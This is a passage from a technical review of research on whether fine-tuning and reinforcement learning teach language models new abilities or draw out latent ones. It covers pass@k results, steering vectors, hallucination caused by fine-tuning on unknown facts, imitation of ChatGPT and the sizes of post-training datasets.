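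Lucky guesses are a more serious difficulty. A program that answered AIME problems with random whole numbers from 0 to 999 would have a 1 in 1,000 chance on each attempt, so with 1,024 attempts per problem it would get about 19 of the 30 problems right at least once. Real models don't guess uniformly, so this isn't the true chance level, but it shows that a correct answer alone is weak evidence of sound reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. After they removed the AIME problems that were easy to guess, there were seven that the untrained model answered correctly, but only rarely. Five of these had at least one sound solution, and a sixth was ambiguous.

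Even a solution that looks sound can reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues show one that Qwen2.5-7B wrote for a problem about how many residents of a town own four items. The model uses the right formula, but it adds four numbers and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then later writes 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, so the answer, 73, is correct. The model had evidently learned a valid method but couldn't yet carry it out reliably.

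The pattern was much the same in programming, where guessing can't explain the results because a solution must pass a set of tests. Of 51 problems from LiveCodeBench, an instruction-tuned Qwen model solved 23 and its further-trained version solved 20. One of those 20 was a problem the original never solved. The further training may have added a new ability, or the original may be able to solve that problem too, but so rarely that none of its attempts succeeded.

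Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave the trained model's solutions a low perplexity, and conclude that the base model could already have written them. But they checked only two problems, and one unlikely token can make a long solution far rarer while barely changing its perplexity.

Developers now use many-attempt scores to judge base models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base and Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-Base can solve difficult tasks without worked examples, but rarely do. It also describes the score as most informative after "the reasoning stage" of the model's development. If base models' training already includes a reasoning stage, their occasional successes are weaker evidence of what ordinary text can teach.

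### Steering a base model through a solution

Venhoff and colleagues tried to build a reasoning model out of a base model and a few steering vectors. They sorted a reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds, according to its internal activations. For each kind, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that behaviour. The base model then wrote the solutions. Wherever its next token differed from the reasoning model's choice, they used the reasoning model to identify which kind of step should come next and added the matching vector. Unlike in the token-swapping experiments described earlier, the base model still produced the text at these points itself.

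The result depended heavily on how the reasoning model had been trained. Steering recovered about 76% of the gap in accuracy for models trained only with reinforcement learning, by changing roughly 5% to 12% of tokens. It recovered about 11% for models that had learned from demonstrations. The models with 32 billion weights make a fair comparison, because their gaps were nearly equal. Their scores on MATH500 were:

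| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| R1-Distill | Solutions from DeepSeek-R1 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |
| QwQ | Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while learning from a stronger model teaches it new ones. Their control experiments support part of this conclusion. When they applied vectors of the wrong kind, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and random vectors made the base model worse.

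The average of 76% makes the result look stronger than it is, though, because it includes small models and easy school problems. On the harder mathematics sets, the models with 7 and 32 billion weights recovered only 49% to 60%. The reasoning model also runs beside the steered model and determines when and how to steer it, which may be the difficult part of reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the failure with R1-Distill could mean the vectors did not capture well what that model had learned.

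In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied what training reuses by looking at backtracking, where a model abandons one approach and tries another. They ran the base model Llama-3.1-8B on solutions written by a version of it that had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They then found a direction in the base model's activations by comparing those shortly before each change of approach with the average. Adding this direction to the distilled model's activations made it backtrack more, but adding it to the base model's did not.

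So the base model already represented something relevant, but didn't act on it by backtracking. Ward and colleagues describe this as reuse of an existing representation. It is equally a case of teaching, because the distilled model had learned to connect the representation to backtracking, which the base model had not. The direction was often active when no backtracking followed, so it can be only part of the mechanism. They also studied only one pair of models.

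*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) examines the order of the steps in models' solutions. Harrasse and colleagues modelled each solution as a series of moves between a few internal states. In all four pairs of models, the reasoning model's moves followed a more definite pattern than the base model's. Nudging base models towards the reasoning models' pattern helped them with some problems they had consistently failed. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens a structure the base model already has. Their experiments can't establish this, because three of their four reasoning models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

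### Stronger teachers and longer training

Distillation seems to extend what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The distilled version stayed well ahead of the original however many attempts both models had, unlike the versions trained with reinforcement learning. This may be because reinforcement learning can reward a solution only after the model has written it, while a teacher's solution can contain a step that the student would take only once in a million attempts.

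This complicates the small-data results, because s1 also learned from a stronger model's solutions. Its thousand examples could have drawn out methods the model already had, taught it new ones, or done both. Venhoff and colleagues tested models distilled from far more data, so their finding doesn't settle which happened in s1.

Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can also take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Yue and colleagues found that raising the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 slightly widened the range of problems the trained model could solve. They leave open whether much more training would let it overtake the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training with a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones, can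 take a model past the base model's limit.

For example, suppose a problem needs five steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts on average. Training on this problem alone, with eight attempts per round, would produce a reward about once in 12,500 rounds. But if the model first trains on problems that need only one of the steps, it earns rewards often. Once it gets each step right 90% of the time, it will solve the five-step problem 59% of the time. If the two models were compared using 1,024 attempts each, this would almost certainly look like a new ability, although the base model could already do each step some of the time.

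## New facts and new skills: where small datasets fail

If fine-tuning mainly draws out abilities a model already has, it should work badly when the training data contain something the model lacks. Facts are the simplest test, because a model can't use general ability to work out where a particular village is. It either learned the location in pretraining or has to learn it from the fine-tuning data.

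### Known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, on sets of about 6,000 short factual questions. To find out what the model already knew, they first asked it each question 170 times. They used ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set they took one greedy answer and 16 random samples. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

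| Group | Base model's answers before tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Greedy answer always right | 24% |
| Maybe known | Greedy answer sometimes right | 23% |
| Weakly known | Greedy answer never right, but at least one random sample right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% |

The tuning sets were all the same size but contained different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it learned in pretraining.

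The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the data made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. After 50 passes the model had learned every example, and the more unknown facts the data contained, the worse it did on new questions. Training for 50 passes on only the known facts did very little harm, so long training alone doesn't explain the drop.

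A simple formula fitted the results well ($R^2=0.86$):

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{kn}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\mathrm{kn}}$ and $N_{\mathrm{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If the model learns unknown facts that make up a tenth of the dataset, its accuracy on other questions falls by about 0.8 percentage points. Learning the same number of known facts raises it by about 0.7 points. The pattern also held, more weakly, for kinds of question not in the training data. Learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies, which suggests it was learning a general habit of answering without knowing.

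Gekhman and colleagues also tuned the model on unknown facts alone. When they stopped early, it still answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly, so evidently it could learn what kind of answer to give even from unknown facts. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy on those questions fell to 55.8%. Accuracy on unknown test questions never rose above 3.2%, which is good evidence that the questions were sorted correctly into known and unknown.

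Training on the maybe known facts gave the highest overall accuracy of any single group (43.6%), compared with 40.5% for the highly known facts. It made the model more reliable on other facts it half knew. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that tuning teaches more than style, since the choice of examples affects how well a model uses its knowledge. This effect is still elicitation in the sense used here, because the model learned the facts in pretraining. The experiment covers only one model and short answers, without the mixture of tasks in ordinary instruction tuning.

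### Learning to guess

Researchers call a plausible but false answer a hallucination. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation of how tuning produces them. When a model can't connect a training question to its answer, it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. The best it can do is a single "blind guess" that ignores the question:

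$$P_{\mathrm{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in D_{\mathrm{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the answer or reward attached to question $x_i$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $P$ is a distribution over answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the blind guess matches the mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples.

Kang and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. In one version of the data, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C, while the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the tuned model came to splitting its answers evenly between B and C.

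For open-ended questions, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know". The tuned model then gave this reply more often as new questions became less familiar. When they gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to random questions instead, familiarity did not affect how often the model gave the reply, so the effect depended on which examples had the label.

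Gekhman and colleagues tried the same remedy on a dataset in which the model didn't know half the facts. After 50 passes with the original answers, the model gave about 39 right and 61 wrong answers per 100 test questions. When "I don't know" replaced the answers to the unknown facts, the model gave about 34 right and 21 wrong answers, and declined to answer the rest.

Rewards can have the same effect. Kang and colleagues trained models with a reward of 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. A blind guess among four options scores $0.25\times2-0.75\times3=-1.75$ on average. When declining to answer also scored −3, guessing was better and the models guessed. When declining scored 0, they declined more often as questions became less familiar.

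*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence of another cause of hallucination. After a model learns new facts, it assigns higher probability to the names in the answers it learned, even in unrelated contexts. Meta took the problem seriously and, according to Gekhman and colleagues, chose instruction data for its Llama 3 models that agreed with what the models had learned in pretraining.

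### How fast a model learns a fact

A fact can also be latent, if a model gives the right answer only occasionally. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, tested whether a model learns such facts faster. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the codes of 800 terms in a catalogue of medical signs and symptoms, where the code for ataxia (poor coordination) is HP:0001251. They counted a code as latent if, before tuning, the model got it right in at least one of 50 randomly sampled answers.

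Each pass through the data showed the model every code in five wordings. The model took an average of 2.9 passes to learn a latent code and 11.4 to learn each of the others. After 20 passes it had learned 98.4% of the latent codes and 69.7% of the rest. Latent codes tend to belong to terms that people write about more, but latent knowledge remained the strongest predictor after the researchers adjusted for this.

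In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on 400 codes from a catalogue of gene functions and tested it on others after each of 20 passes through the training data. Of 379 codes that it had got wrong before training and never saw during it, the model gave only 5.8% correctly in at least one test. This is expected, since knowing one code doesn't reveal another. The codes it got right were more often latent, so training probably brought out some weak memories. A few may also have been chance fluctuations, since one correct answer in 20 tests was enough to count.

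These codes show why a few examples can't teach many facts. Picking one code out of the roughly 19,000 in the medical catalogue takes about 14 bits, so 800 unrelated codes take about 11,000 bits, or 1.4 kilobytes. That is very little information, but it has to come from outside the model, and the model can't infer the remaining codes from a small sample.

### Memorised facts that the model can't use

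A model may be unable to reason with a fact it has learned. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, taught models pairs of biomedical or academic facts. In one pair, the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos, and the drug mecasermin targets this gene. The test question is which drug targets the genes expressed in embryos.

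The six models, which had between 1 and 8 billion weights, recalled 97% to almost 100% of the individual facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of these two-step questions. They correctly answered 77% to 98% of questions about what two things have in common, which are easier because the right answer is also the answer to each of the memorised questions.

Dai and colleagues then copied the model's activations for the subject of the question from one layer to another. This added no information about the facts, yet it raised accuracy on two-step questions by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. They compared it with two other methods on the biomedical questions:

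| Model | No help | Prompt to reason step by step | Activations from an unrelated fact | Model's own activations, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

The figures in the last column are an upper limit, because the researchers used whichever layers worked best. They still suggest that the models had stored many facts in a form that the rest of the network couldn't use.

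Dai and colleagues propose that training stores new facts in early or late layers, while reasoning happens in the middle layers. Once the model recalls a fact correctly, its loss is close to zero, so further training does little to make the fact available in other layers. They tested this by adding a term to the loss that makes a middle layer's activations resemble those of a later layer. Accuracy on two-step questions nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about 20% in two Llama models, while recall was unaffected.

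Teaching and elicitation overlap here. Fine-tuning taught the models the facts, but left the ability to reason with them latent.

### Copying a stronger model

A small dataset can also fail to pass on skills. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to copy ChatGPT by tuning weaker models on its answers. They tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, taken from nearly 90,000 conversations and answers that people had posted online.

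People rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Tuning also brought the style closer to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA model did so 13% of the time and the tuned one 81%. But the tuned models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, on MMLU, programming problems and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. When asked how one machine learning method improves on another, the best imitation model gave a well-organised answer that was completely wrong.

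Adding more general conversations did not help, but a larger base model and narrower training data did. Training on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions raised the 13-billion-weight model's score on that test from 20 to 27, while training on the general conversations lowered it to 15. ChatGPT itself scored 31. The short training answers were mostly about facts not on the test, so they probably helped the model use knowledge it already had. The test also requires an exact match, which favours short answers over conversational ones, so both changes in score may partly reflect format.

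Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would take either a better base model or an enormous amount of imitation data. Developers have since used far more data and chosen it more carefully. *Hugging Face's SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-weight model that learned from 35 billion tokens of worked reasoning, much of it from DeepSeek-R1. That is over 200 times as much text as Gudibande and colleagues used. The finished model scored 36.7% on the 2025 AIME problems when it reasoned at length and 9.3% when it didn't. Both scores come from the same trained model, so they don't show how much the imitation contributed.

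This and the distillation gains in the previous section suggest that the 2023 conclusion was too pessimistic about reasoning. A student can reuse steps from a worked solution on other problems, while a fact about one person usually answers questions only about that person. The newer results are compatible with Gudibande and colleagues' findings about narrow data, since developers aimed much of the later training at mathematics and programming.

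### Why developers still use large datasets

Instruction datasets grew quickly before LIMA made small ones popular. The original FLAN had 62 datasets. Google's Flan 2022 collection, which Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Flan Collection*, has 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples. To see whether the extra tasks helped, the researchers tuned five sizes of T5 on task sets ranging from eight tasks to the whole collection.

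Each doubling of the number of tasks raised scores on MMLU, which the collection left out, by about the same amount. All but the smallest model were still improving at the largest number of tasks. Scores on tasks included in training peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell a little, which suggests that the extra tasks mainly helped the models handle unfamiliar requests.

Some of the gain came from using the same datasets in more ways. Like the original FLAN, the collection includes reversed tasks. When Longpre and colleagues left these out, the MMLU score of the 3-billion-weight model fell from 50.3% to 41.7%. Reversed tasks train the model to write text that it otherwise only reads, so they could teach it new abilities as well as elicit ones it already has.

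Current recipes also use large datasets. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes an open recipe for post-training Meta's Llama 3.1 models. In a course on RLHF, Lambert draws on this recipe for a rule of thumb of about a million prompts for supervised fine-tuning. Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, uses about twice as many. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning for both the chat and reasoning versions. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), which reuses the chat version's datasets, gives their sizes.

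| Recipe | Supervised data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | About 1 million prompts (rule of thumb) | Comparisons of its own answers with other models' |
| SmolLM3 | 35 billion tokens of reasoning, then 1.8 billion tokens of varied examples | Tülu 3's pairs and new synthetic ones |
| Olmo 3 (chat version) | 2,152,112 examples | 259,922 pairs |

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, gives a lower figure of 150,000 preference pairs.

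These datasets are much larger than LIMA's thousand examples but still small compared with pretraining. SmolLM3's 1.8 billion tokens of varied examples are about 0.016% of its 11.2 trillion pretraining tokens, a share close to FLAN's. Adding the reasoning data brings the total to about 0.3%.

Much of the size of instruction-tuning datasets comes from the range of skills they cover. Olmo 3's supervised data include about 302,000 examples from users' conversations with chatbots, 228,000 on using software tools, 186,000 on Python programming and 137,000 on following precise instructions. Lambert and colleagues began with a list of skills, from mathematics to safety, and gathered data for each. When Hugging Face found too few reasoning examples for multi-turn and multilingual conversation, it used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to generate more. Gudibande and colleagues found that tuning helps mainly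 with the skills its data cover. If that holds generally, a general assistant will need data for many skills, even if each skill needs only a modest amount.

Developers also want reliability. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish the task 36% of the time, while one at 99.9% will finish it 95% of the time. Someone who tries both on single steps may hardly notice the difference. More data could therefore be worthwhile long after a model has shown that it can do each step, which fits the steadily rising scores Raghavendra and colleagues reported.

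It is less clear how much of this training adds new abilities. Lambert and colleagues report scores for their largest model, with 405 billion weights, after each stage:

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | Then preference learning | Then rewards for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall (PopQA) | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
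| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |

The later stages greatly improved the chat score but did not improve factual recall, as one would expect if they mainly changed how the model used its knowledge. The gain in mathematics could reflect either a new skill or more reliable use of an old one. The table omits the base model, so it doesn't show what supervised fine-tuning added.

Lambert says that larger models mostly need less supervised data, and that much of it doesn't help them. This fits elicitation, since a larger model has more abilities to elicit. But larger models may simply learn everything from fewer examples. He also warns that supervised fine-tuning has become hard to distinguish from mid-training, the stage after the main pretraining. SmolLM3, for example, learned from 35 billion tokens of reasoning during mid-training.

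The size of these datasets also doesn't prove that developers need all the data. Developers can use other models to generate much of it cheaply, and SmolLM3's supervised fine-tuning processed only about 8 billion tokens, counting repeats. A developer who can easily train on two million examples has little reason to find out whether 50,000 would be enough.

### Signs of teaching

Slow learning, a need for many examples and poor transfer all suggest that training is teaching the model something new, though any one of them alone can mislead.

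Learning speed, like excess description length, depends on the training procedure, so it is informative only as a comparison. Otherwise, a slow run might only be badly tuned. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi compared latent and other codes within the same training run.

The total number of examples is also a poor guide, because a large dataset may serve many separate purposes. How the number needed grows with the amount being taught is more revealing. Teaching a model twice as many unrelated codes takes about twice as many examples, whereas a model that has learned to answer in a given format can use that format for any number of questions.

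Poor transfer is a better sign that a model was taught new facts than that it was taught a new skill. A model that learns long division from scratch should be able to divide numbers it never saw in training, so success on new problems doesn't prove that it already had the skill. To find out whether it did, researchers have to test the base model first. Even repeated failure doesn't fully rule out the skill, as the pass@$k$ calculations showed.
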